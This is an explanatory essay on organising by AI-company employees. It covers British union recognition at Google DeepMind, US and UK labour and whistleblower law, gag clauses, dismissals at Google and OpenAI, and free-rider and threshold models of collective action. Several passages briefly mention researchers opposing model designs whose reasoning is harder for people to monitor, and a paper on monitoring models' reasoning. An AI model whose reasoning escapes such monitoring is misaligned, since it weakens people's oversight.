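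In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) identified three grounds on which AI workers claimed a say during a decade of activism. Some were subject to an AI system. Others wanted control over what their labour produced, or argued that they knew the technology from close up. The last two grounds resemble what doctors and engineers say about professional responsibility, and they give well-paid people with secure jobs a reason to organise. Teaching also attracts people with strong ideals, and about a third of Americans in education jobs are union members. Professional ideals can keep staff loyal while the company appears to share them, but can turn them against it if they think it no longer does.

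### Two campaigns at Google in Britain

Google's British staff have tried both kinds of organising, with the same two unions. The ordinary union drive was a joint campaign for recognition that the CWU and Unite, a large general union, launched in August 2024, going by the date on Unite (2024). Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* attributes it to the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. The accompanying *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, also from Unite, was open to all Google employees in the country and called for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

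In November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent public body that decides union recognition disputes in Britain, published an outcome in a case between the two unions and Google UK. The listing, *CAC Outcome* (2025), names the parties but not the subject. The case probably arose from the company-wide campaign, because the unions had collected their petition to show to the Committee. Google told Nolan in May 2026 that it recognised no union at DeepMind or anywhere else in Google UK, so the case did not lead to recognition.

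DeepMind staff started organising in February 2025 in response to Alphabet dropping its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired. Two of them told Steinhorn that they drew on Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which had no single leader. Staff wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that the union might seek a place in Google's ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

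In spring 2026, 98% of the CWU members who voted at DeepMind backed a request for union recognition. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, citing the Guardian, dates the vote to April, while the union dates it to early May. Only union members took part, and they can be expected to want their union recognised. The rest of the staff have not yet voted, although headlines announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise.

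### How a British union wins recognition

The unions then began a legal procedure that the Employment Rights Act 2025 had made easier. The new rules took effect on 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request.

1. The request. The union writes to the employer and names the group of staff for whom it wants to bargain. The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. The CWU and Unite wrote in early May. On 19 May DeepMind's management turned down voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).
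2. The talks. An offer to negotiate opens a period of 20 working days, which the two sides can agree to extend. Muvija M (2026), in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, notes that this delayed any attempt to force recognition. The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU told Wired that management had treated them as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.
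3. The application. If talks fail, the union can apply to the Committee, as the CWU and Unite did on 12 November. At least 10% of the proposed group must already be members. Until April the union also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition, usually with a petition, but *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the Committee's own notice, confirms that this requirement has gone. Ministers can cut the membership threshold further, to as little as 2%, according to Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, a guide by a law firm that acts for unions.
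4. The bargaining unit. The two sides try to agree on which staff the union would represent, and the Committee decides if they cannot. It had to do so in 13 cases in the year to March 2026 and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).
5. The ballot. Everyone in the unit can vote, and the union needs a simple majority of the votes cast. Before April the yes votes also had to equal at least 40% of the whole unit. A union with more than half the unit as members can ask for recognition without a ballot, and 16 unions got it that way in the year to March, compared with 11 ballots held.
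6. The bargaining arrangement. After a win, the union and the employer agree on how they will negotiate, or the Committee imposes a method. The employer then has to negotiate, but it does not have to agree to anything.

Choosing DeepMind rather than the whole of Google UK made the early steps much easier. Google has about 7,000 British employees, so a company-wide application would need roughly 700 members and, under the old rules, evidence that thousands of people probably supported it. A unit of 1,000 needs only 100 members. Such a unit is still large for Britain, where the average in the year to March 2025 was 93 workers, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

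Sources disagree about the size of the unit. The CWU says "over 1,000" and Wired reports about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and describes that as the whole London office. Wired's figure may cover a narrower group within the office. If Google and the unions disagree about who belongs in the unit, the Committee will have to decide.

The change to the ballot threshold could decide the result. If 300 people in a unit of 1,000 voted, the union would lose under the old rule even if all of them said yes, because it needed at least 400 yes votes. Now 151 would be enough. The organisers hope that more than half the unit will vote, and they have reason to want a high turnout even though the law no longer requires it. Osborne Clarke doubts how effective recognition will be where only a few workers are members. A company can more easily refuse a demand if it knows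 that most staff would not strike for it.

The organisers also need votes from colleagues who disagree with them about military work. Sofia Liguori, the researcher who resigned over it, said that many colleagues accept an "us-versus-them" argument for defending the West, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She found much wider opposition to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In an email to all UK staff on the day of the application, the organisers asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Someone who approves of arming allies might still vote for a union to get that say.

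The ballot had not taken place by early December, and no date was public. In 2024–25, recognition cases took an average of 22 weeks from application to decision. At that speed, this case would finish in about April 2027. A union that loses a recognition ballot generally has to wait three years before applying again for the same group.

Prospect, a union for professionals and specialists, has started with the more modest right of access, which a union can use to recruit. It has an access agreement with Meta as well as the one with Google that Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported. Neither company has to bargain with Prospect as a result, and Prospect cannot stop either from taking a contract. Access might still help, because most staff at any AI developer have never belonged to a union and hear about unions mainly from their employer.

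### What would Google have to negotiate about?

When Google refused the unions' request for recognition in May, it said recognition would cover pay, hours and holidays, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn writes that Google's legal argument is that staff could not use bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on.

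Google is right about what the law can force it to do. When the Committee orders an employer to bargain, the order covers only pay, hours and holidays, though the employer can choose to negotiate about anything else. Unite similarly tells Google staff that a recognised union negotiates over those three subjects, consults over health and safety, redundancies and business transfers, and can "raise other issues of collective interest". The union could therefore raise a Pentagon contract at a meeting, but Google could refuse to discuss it. This limit seems to have worried staff in the earlier campaign too, because Unite's list of their common questions includes whether recognition for "just pay, hours & holidays" is too limiting.

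Some of the DeepMind demands are closer to those subjects than others. Ending a military contract would change whom Google sells to, while a right to refuse a project would change what employees have to do and whether the company can discipline them for declining. Many employment contracts already cover duties and discipline. Google can decline to negotiate over either demand, but the difference matters if the union ever calls a strike.

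British law protects strikes over more subjects than it requires employers to discuss. To be protected, a strike must relate mainly to matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline. In 1977 a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a dispute about employment and blocked the action. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract clause allowing staff to refuse such broadcasts, much like the clause DeepMind's organisers are asking for.

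They could not rely on his remark, however. In 1982 another senior judge, Lord Cross, warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by demanding a new clause. Parliament also tightened the definition that year. A demand for a real right to refuse work would probably have a better chance in court than a demand to cancel the contracts, but a judge might decide that the clause was a pretext.

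The organisers have also discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. British unions do not need recognition to call industrial action, but they must win a ballot of their members. A successful ballot now allows action for 12 months instead of six, and unions must give the employer ten days' notice, according to *Trade union law*, the government's guidance. Liguori told The Intercept that staff "should have gone on strike this year".

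In the United States, once employees have a recognised union, their employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", known as mandatory subjects. Either side may propose other topics, known as permissive subjects, but the other can decline to discuss them. The Supreme Court set out this distinction in a 1958 case about the manufacturer Borg-Warner. A union that strikes to force agreement on a permissive subject breaks the law.

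A later case concerned a decision much like the one DeepMind's staff object to. First National Maintenance, a cleaning company, dropped a nursing home as a customer and dismissed the people who had worked there. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on its employees, but not over whether to keep the customer. By the same reasoning, an American union probably could not make Google negotiate over whether to keep the Pentagon as a customer. It would have a stronger case for bargaining over the discipline of people who refuse to work on the contract, or over the hours and staffing of a team that tests models, because these are conditions of employment. The American list of bargaining subjects is more open to argument than Britain's list of three.

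Even if workers won the clause, they might not be able to enforce it, because British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it states in writing that it is. A right to refuse work could still become enforceable if Google wrote it into each person's employment contract. That makes it a more achievable demand than a promise to stop selling to armies, which would be much harder to protect this way because it is not a term of anybody's job.

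### Unions that bargain for the public

Some unions have won commitments for the public even though their employers could refuse to discuss them. In the best-known example, Chicago's teachers went on strike in October 2019 and closed the city's schools for 11 days. They wanted higher pay, but also smaller classes, more nurses and social workers, and affordable housing for poor families. State law at the time let the school board refuse to bargain over class sizes and staffing, and the city argued that the union could not lawfully strike over them.

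The teachers were also in dispute over pay, so they had a lawful reason to strike, and the city could not end the strike without dealing with their other demands. The final agreement set aside $35 million a year to reduce overcrowded classes and promised every school a nurse and a social worker within the contract's five years. The city did not agree to the wider housing programme. In 2021 Illinois restored the union's right to bargain over class sizes.

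In practice, therefore, unions and public campaigns are not sharply distinct. Smaller classes benefit children and also make a teacher's job easier, so members had two reasons to strike for them. The demand that failed, for housing, was the least related to their work. DeepMind's union might make more progress in the same way, by adding demands for time to test models properly, or for the right to refuse work, to a pay dispute over which it could lawfully strike. It would first need members who cared enough about their pay to strike, and they may be hard to find at a company that pays so well.

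Teachers also have advantages that AI researchers lack. A school strike affects thousands of families on its first morning, and the parents can vote against the mayor. A private company answers to customers and shareholders rather than voters. In 1976, for example, union representatives at the British arms maker Lucas Aerospace responded to job cuts with a plan for about 150 socially useful products, including kidney machines and heat pumps, that the factories could make instead of weapons. Management refused to negotiate over the plan and had no legal duty to do so.

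Unlike a school district, Google can also move work elsewhere. DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly. An agreement in London would cover only the London unit. If the staff there won the right to refuse military projects, Google could send those projects to California.

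## What protects AI employees who organise or speak out?

Employees of American AI companies have some legal protection when they organise, even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", which lawyers call concerted activity. An employer that dismisses people for it breaks the law. The National Labor Relations Board can order the company to take them back and pay their lost wages, but it cannot fine the company, and a contested case can last for years.

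In the standard example, a Baltimore employer dismissed seven workers without a union after they walked out of a freezing machine shop in 1959. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* recounts that the Board found that they had acted together to protest about the lack of heat and that the law protected them. The Supreme Court agreed in 1962. Two people are normally enough for an action to count as concerted. One can be enough if she speaks for colleagues or is trying to get them to act with her, but this law does not protect someone who complains purely on her own behalf.

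### Where American labour law stops

The act excludes supervisors (people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others) and managers who help to set company policy, so the directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Google's chief executive probably had no protection under it. A senior researcher who assigns work to a few juniors may not know whether she counts as a supervisor until the Board decides. The act also excludes self-employed contractors, though a rater on an outsourcing firm's payroll has rights against that firm.

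To be protected, employees whom the act covers must also be pursuing their interests as employees. In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court read this requirement broadly. A union at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that urged employees to write to their legislators against an anti-union clause in the state constitution. The newsletter also criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and told readers to register to vote. The company objected that none of this concerned its relations with the union. The Court ruled for the employees, even though they already earned more than the minimum wage. It held that workers may try to improve their position through legislators and courts, and may support the employees of other companies. The D.C. Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, took the ruling to mean that a subject does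 not lose protection just because it is political. But the Supreme Court also warned that the link between a cause and the employees' own interests can become too weak for the act to apply, and it did not say at what point.

An earlier case shows that employees can lose legal protection when they speak for the public. In 1949 technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were arguing with their employer, Jefferson Standard, over whether an arbitrator should review dismissals. They picketed for weeks in their free time without trouble. Then some of them distributed 5,000 handbills that did not mention the dispute. The handbills suggested that the company treated Charlotte as a "second-class city", since it showed only filmed programmes and lacked the equipment to cover local ball games. The company dismissed ten technicians, and in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local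 Union No. 1229* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to reinstate the nine who had taken part. The Court wrote that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge of an employee than disloyalty". Nobody had found the handbills deliberately false, but the Court held it against the technicians that they wrote as experts on the public's behalf and asked for nothing for themselves.

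AI safety researchers usually write in much the same way. A letter from disinterested experts may persuade readers better than one about the signers' own hours, but it gives the signers a weaker legal case. In 2004 the Board held that the law did not protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a New York nursing home to a state hotline, because they had acted for the residents and not for the staff. If they had complained that they were too hot themselves, their case would have resembled the one in Baltimore. Even a link to a workplace demand may not protect workers. Employees of a Minneapolis sandwich franchise campaigned for paid sick leave with posters warning customers that ill employees might be making their food. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the franchise could fire them for attacking its product.

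By these standards, the law would probably protect employees who test models if they demanded more safety staff on the grounds that they are overworked. Colleagues in other teams could support them, since the law protects solidarity. Protection would be less certain if they cited only danger to the public. A demand for whistleblower protection is even more likely to be protected, because it concerns what the company may punish the employees themselves for. But protection for making the demand would not cover leaking a confidential document in the meantime.

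A demand to halt the training of a model is the hardest to protect, because it concerns what the company makes. Employees could argue that the model would automate their own jobs, and under *Eastex* they could take that argument to Congress as well as to management. In *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, Gaskins (2026) similarly thinks that employees' climate campaigns can qualify for protection if they present climate change as a workplace issue. Courts don't have to accept his reasoning. If a letter warned of human extinction and added a sentence about jobs, a judge would be unsure which concern had motivated the signers.

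### Is a union of two enough?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that employees could get most of what they need by putting up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" and finding two people to stand behind it. He is right about the number, because the company could not lawfully punish even two people for belonging to the group or for planning demands with colleagues.

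What they did next would matter more. In one of his examples, members jointly refuse to develop a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. American law protects employees who stop work altogether, but generally not those who stay at work, draw their pay and refuse the tasks they dislike. OpenAI could probably dismiss the members even if their complaint was about working conditions.

A full strike carries a different risk, because since 1938 the Supreme Court has let employers hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Replaced strikers legally remain employees, although Alexander describes them in a footnote as being fired afterwards. If they have asked to come back and have not found equivalent work, the company must offer them vacancies as these arise, though that could take years. Strikers have stronger rights if the company's lawbreaking caused the strike.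 Staff who walked out because the company had illegally dismissed an organiser could have their jobs back as soon as they offered to return, even if the company had to let their replacements go.

Alexander thinks frontier researchers can mostly ignore these rules because they are so hard to replace and firing them would be a public relations disaster. He points out that they could even strike over something unrelated to their work and lose only their legal protection. Steinhorn adds that AI changes so fast that a company may replace a model before a new hire has learned to work on it.

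This is convincing for a dozen leading researchers who act together. It is less convincing for recruiters, junior engineers and others whom a developer could replace, or for foreign workers on H-1B visas, who usually have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Former employees have no job to lose, so companies have used contracts to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the employment contract said only that departing employees had to sign a "general release", which normally means giving up the right to sue. When they left, they found that OpenAI's version also forbade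 criticism. The post questioned whether a company could lawfully add such a term without warning, but employees would have had to risk their equity to find out.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. Within a week of the report, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic had used such agreements too. That July it told people who had signed one that they could say so, and that it would not enforce the agreement against anyone raising safety concerns.

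The thirteen current and former employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these deal with illegal activity, and nobody had yet regulated the risks that worried them. According to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes, they asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of risks;
- an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns;
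- a culture that allows open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information after other processes have failed.

The last request was the most ambitious because it would have required the company to accept someone else's judgement that its own process had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", but this did not commit it to any of the four requests.

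### California's whistleblower law

California later adopted some of the letter's proposals in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or use contracts to stop them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the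 same action without the report.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside contractors, and it may not cover an engineer on another team who discovers a danger, although an older Californian law would still protect her if she reported suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 covers reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists or to independent evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast gets no protection from SB 53 unless she can point to a specific danger on that scale.

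### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

British staff at Google DeepMind discovered in October 2026 that their contracts resembled OpenAI's old exit terms. On 21 October Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she was not supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, who had also just resigned over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for whistleblowing and that he had formally complained about it in September without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Current employees then checked their own contracts. Dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, some posting an emoji that read "1984".

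Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to somebody's health or safety. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than disclosures to a regulator. For example, the worker usually has to show that she raised the matter internally first or had reason to fear punishment if she did, and that she was not acting for personal gain.

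Section 43J does not affect the rest of the clause. A DeepMind researcher with evidence that a system endangers civilians might be able to publish it lawfully, but the act does not protect a researcher's opinion that Google should not work for armies at all, because that work is lawful. Few people can tell in advance how a tribunal would classify what they want to say. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Paul (2026) reports Kirsch as saying that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Google answered that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation.

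Google then gave way in stages. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new hires' contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment. They could still restrict it during employment, and existing contracts did not change. NDTV reports that current staff told The Washington Post they wanted the clause removed completely from existing contracts. Steinhorn writes that by 1 December the company was looking to amend those contracts too. If it does, two people who resigned and publicly broke the rule will have got it changed for current staff.

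### Dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Companies seldom say they dismissed someone for organising. In late 2019 Google dismissed five employees who had been active in protests or organising there. It said four had repeatedly searched for and shared colleagues' documents that were unrelated to their own jobs, and the fifth had misused a security tool to show colleagues a message about their right to organise. The five called the dismissals retaliation. A year later the labour board's lawyers filed a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on employees and illegally dismissing two of the five.

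Google gave a similar reason in 2021 when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team. It said she had moved confidential files out of the company, according to iDNES.cz's *Kritizovala nucený odchod kolegyně, tak Google propustil taky manažerku*. Mitchell had publicly criticised the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who said Google had fired her over a research paper. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation.

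In April 2024, Google employees sat in at offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count. The company said that all of them had taken part in disruption and that some had physically blocked colleagues. The organisers said that Google had also dismissed bystanders, and they complained to the labour board. Their legal position was difficult because the protest was against a customer, and American courts have refused since 1939 to protect employees who occupy their employer's premises. The dismissals did publicise the contract. Liguori, who later helped to organise at DeepMind, told Democracy Now! that she first learned of the contract from the dismissals, according to HR NEWS.

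In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they were alleged to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three had openly criticised the pace or safety of AI development. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Inside the company, they had argued against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

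On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique of this kind, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. A week later, it says, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

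The researchers say they were given different reasons for being fired. Korbak was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, though he was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she had opened an executive's email. She says she did so by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying nothing was put in writing. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

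OpenAI responded on 9 October that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Its full statement mentions a breach that went beyond anything in the researchers' published letter but does not describe it (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem.

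Alexander's claim that the accusations "now seem to be false" goes further than the public evidence. The shifting explanations and the lack of anything in writing make OpenAI's account harder to believe, but a company looking for a real leak would naturally question the people who talked most to outsiders. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that OpenAI would have good reason to hide its motive if it had retaliated, so its denial can do little to reassure the remaining staff. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties.

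If the three brought a case under American labour law, they would have to show that their campaign had enough to do with their own working conditions, which is doubtful for an argument about model design. They would also have to show that the campaign contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed them over the information anyway. SB 53 might cover what they told their managers, if they had warned of a specific catastrophic danger, but not what they told Greenblatt.

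The episode also counts against Alexander's view that scarcity makes legal protection nearly unnecessary. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni even though they had led a widely cited paper on monitoring models' reasoning, and their dismissal made international news. Three people are far fewer than the dozens Alexander has in mind, and no walkout followed. A developer can withstand losing a few scarce researchers at a time, so scarcity protects them only if their colleagues are ready to leave with them.

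## Why would anyone join if everyone shares the gains?

A safety commitment is a public good, which means that nobody can stop others from benefiting from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A union pay rise is close to a public good, but only for the staff the agreement covers.

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume explained why large groups struggle to provide such benefits (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*). Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

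Many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a common interest does not guarantee this, even if everyone in the group is rational and wants the same thing. Each member of a large group would prefer that the others contribute. He noted that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism. He concluded that large groups organise only when compulsion or a private reward gives each person a separate reason to take part.

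### The arithmetic of joining

Olson compared what a member would gain from the good with what it would cost to provide. Campaigns can fail, so a potential member must also ask how much difference she makes to the chance of success. A self-interested person joins only if

p × b > c

where p is the amount by which her joining raises the chance of success, b is the benefit to her if the campaign succeeds, and c is her cost of joining.

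Suppose a safety commitment is worth $2,000 to each of a developer's 1,000 employees. Joining the campaign costs $300 in dues, time and risk, and each member adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. An employee who joins can expect to gain only $2 (0.001 × $2,000) herself, while her colleagues together gain $1,998, so she stays out, and so does everyone else. If all 1,000 joined, success would be certain, and they would get a commitment worth $2 million to them at a total cost of $300,000.

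Someone deciding whether to join might worry that if she stays out, others will too and the campaign will collapse. Olson answered that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody changes plans because of it.

The result may be different for a leading researcher. If her name adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, her expected gain is $400, which is more than joining costs her. (She would break even at 15 points.) Her colleagues then benefit without contributing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The two researchers who defied Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism similarly benefited colleagues who had risked nothing.

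Concern for other people can also change the result. Suppose the commitment is worth $10 to each of a million outsiders, and an ordinary employee values a dollar to them as much as ten cents to herself. Their $10 million is then worth $1 million to her, and because her joining raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it adds $1,000 of expected value. If she cared as much about her 999 colleagues but ignored the outsiders, her concern would add only about $200, and she would still stay out.

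| Who decides | Points added to the chance of success | Value she counts | Expected gain | Joins at a cost of $300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee, own benefit only | 0.1 | $2,000 | $2 | No |
| Leading researcher, own benefit only | 20 | $2,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Ordinary employee who counts colleagues at a tenth | 0.1 | $201,800 | $202 | No |
| Ordinary employee who counts outsiders at a tenth | 0.1 | $1,002,000 | $1,002 | Yes |

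### Why safety campaigns need idealists in senior jobs

The $2,000 is a plausible private benefit from a campaign over pay, but a safety commitment may be worth no more to the people who build a model than to anyone else. If it is worth only $10 to the leading researcher, her 20 points give her an expected gain of $2, and she stays out too. But if she also values each of the million outsiders' gains at a tenth of her own, joining adds about $200,000 in expected value. Influence alone therefore gives her little reason to join a safety campaign, but it makes her concern for others count 200 times as much as an ordinary colleague's.

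Wage campaigns also face the free-rider problem, but they start with members who want something for themselves, and they can get much of their power from large numbers of ordinary workers stopping work together. A safety campaign usually has to find people who care about strangers, and it gains most when some of them hold jobs that are hard to fill. The April 2026 letter at Google against classified work attracted senior signers and still failed, so even a good number of senior signers may add much less than 20 points.

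Olson doubted that unselfishness would help. Even a farmer who cared only about other farmers would not cut his output to raise their prices, he wrote, because no one would notice the difference. He compared such a sacrifice to trying to hold back a flood with a pail. The comparison is weaker for a campaign that either wins or loses. One more member may have only a small chance of deciding the outcome, but if she does decide it, a million people get the whole benefit. In a footnote about utopian movements, Olson accepted that a minuscule increase in the chance of an enormous benefit could justify joining. He also called his theory "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which resemble safety campaigns more than wage unions do.

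However, the unselfish calculation depends heavily on guesses. If each member added a hundredth of a point instead of a tenth, the employee who counts the benefits to outsiders would create only about $100 of expected value and would stay out. Few people know their own influence to within a factor of ten. Others may join without calculating, because they would feel ashamed to stay out. Olson accepted that conscience could work this way, since only those who do not contribute feel guilty, but he did not use it to explain any of his cases because he saw no way to prove anyone's motives.

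### Free-riding, fear and disagreement

Low participation can have causes other than free-riding. A free rider wants the commitment but hopes others will win it for her. Someone else may want it just as much and be willing to do her part, but fear being the only one who speaks up. As more people sign, the free rider has less reason to join because the campaign looks able to win without her, while the person who was afraid becomes more willing to sign. Pride can also keep people out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people refuse to contribute because they don't want to be a "sucker" whom others exploit, even when the benefits of contributing would outweigh the burden.

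Fear of dismissal overlaps with fear of acting alone, since a company can punish three people more easily than 300. But an engineer whose visa depends on her job may still be too afraid of dismissal to join, even if the campaign is popular. She needs legal protection or anonymity more than she needs other people to join her. The anonymous signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were probably not tempted to free-ride, since they had already gone to the trouble of signing, but many must have worried about what would happen if their employer or colleagues found out.

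Other employees stay out because they think the demand is wrong. Some of DeepMind's staff believe that the company should help to arm Western governments, and they would not join a campaign against military contracts even if it required no effort or money, carried no risk and was certain to succeed. Olson set this problem aside by assuming that everyone in the group agreed. He knew that this was unrealistic, but it strengthened his conclusion, because a group that cannot organise when its members agree is unlikely to do better when they don't. Organisers cannot win over employees who oppose the demand by offering them better protection, so they have to persuade them or change the demand.

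Free-riding also poorly explains why few people sign a letter, since signing takes only a few minutes. More than 99% of Alphabet's staff did not sign the April letter, and most of them were probably not trying to save the effort. They may have feared the consequences, disagreed with the letter, or never seen it. People are much more tempted to free-ride when joining means paying dues, attending evening meetings or losing wages in a strike.

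### How one person can stop a movement

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, because being one of only a few strikers is dangerous. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

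Imagine 100 employees deciding whether to sign a public letter. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must sign before they will. One person has a threshold of 0 and will sign even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Their two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

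If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the letter ends with one name. The first person still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two signatures before signing. The other 99 employees are the same, and the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter put the process into an equation. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share that has acted by round t. The share in the next round is then

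r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the movement stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original group, 2% of people have thresholds of 1% or less, so one signature leads to a second. In the altered group only 1% do, and the letter stops at 1%.

An outsider could easily misread the two results. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the other. A manager who receives a letter with one signature may similarly conclude that the staff are content, even though dozens would have signed if a few others had gone first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give a more extreme example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody acts because nobody has a threshold of zero.

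Anthropic's staff may have been in a similar position until Jacob Coxon resigned and gave them an example to follow, though the July attack on Hugging Face had probably already lowered many people's thresholds for acting.

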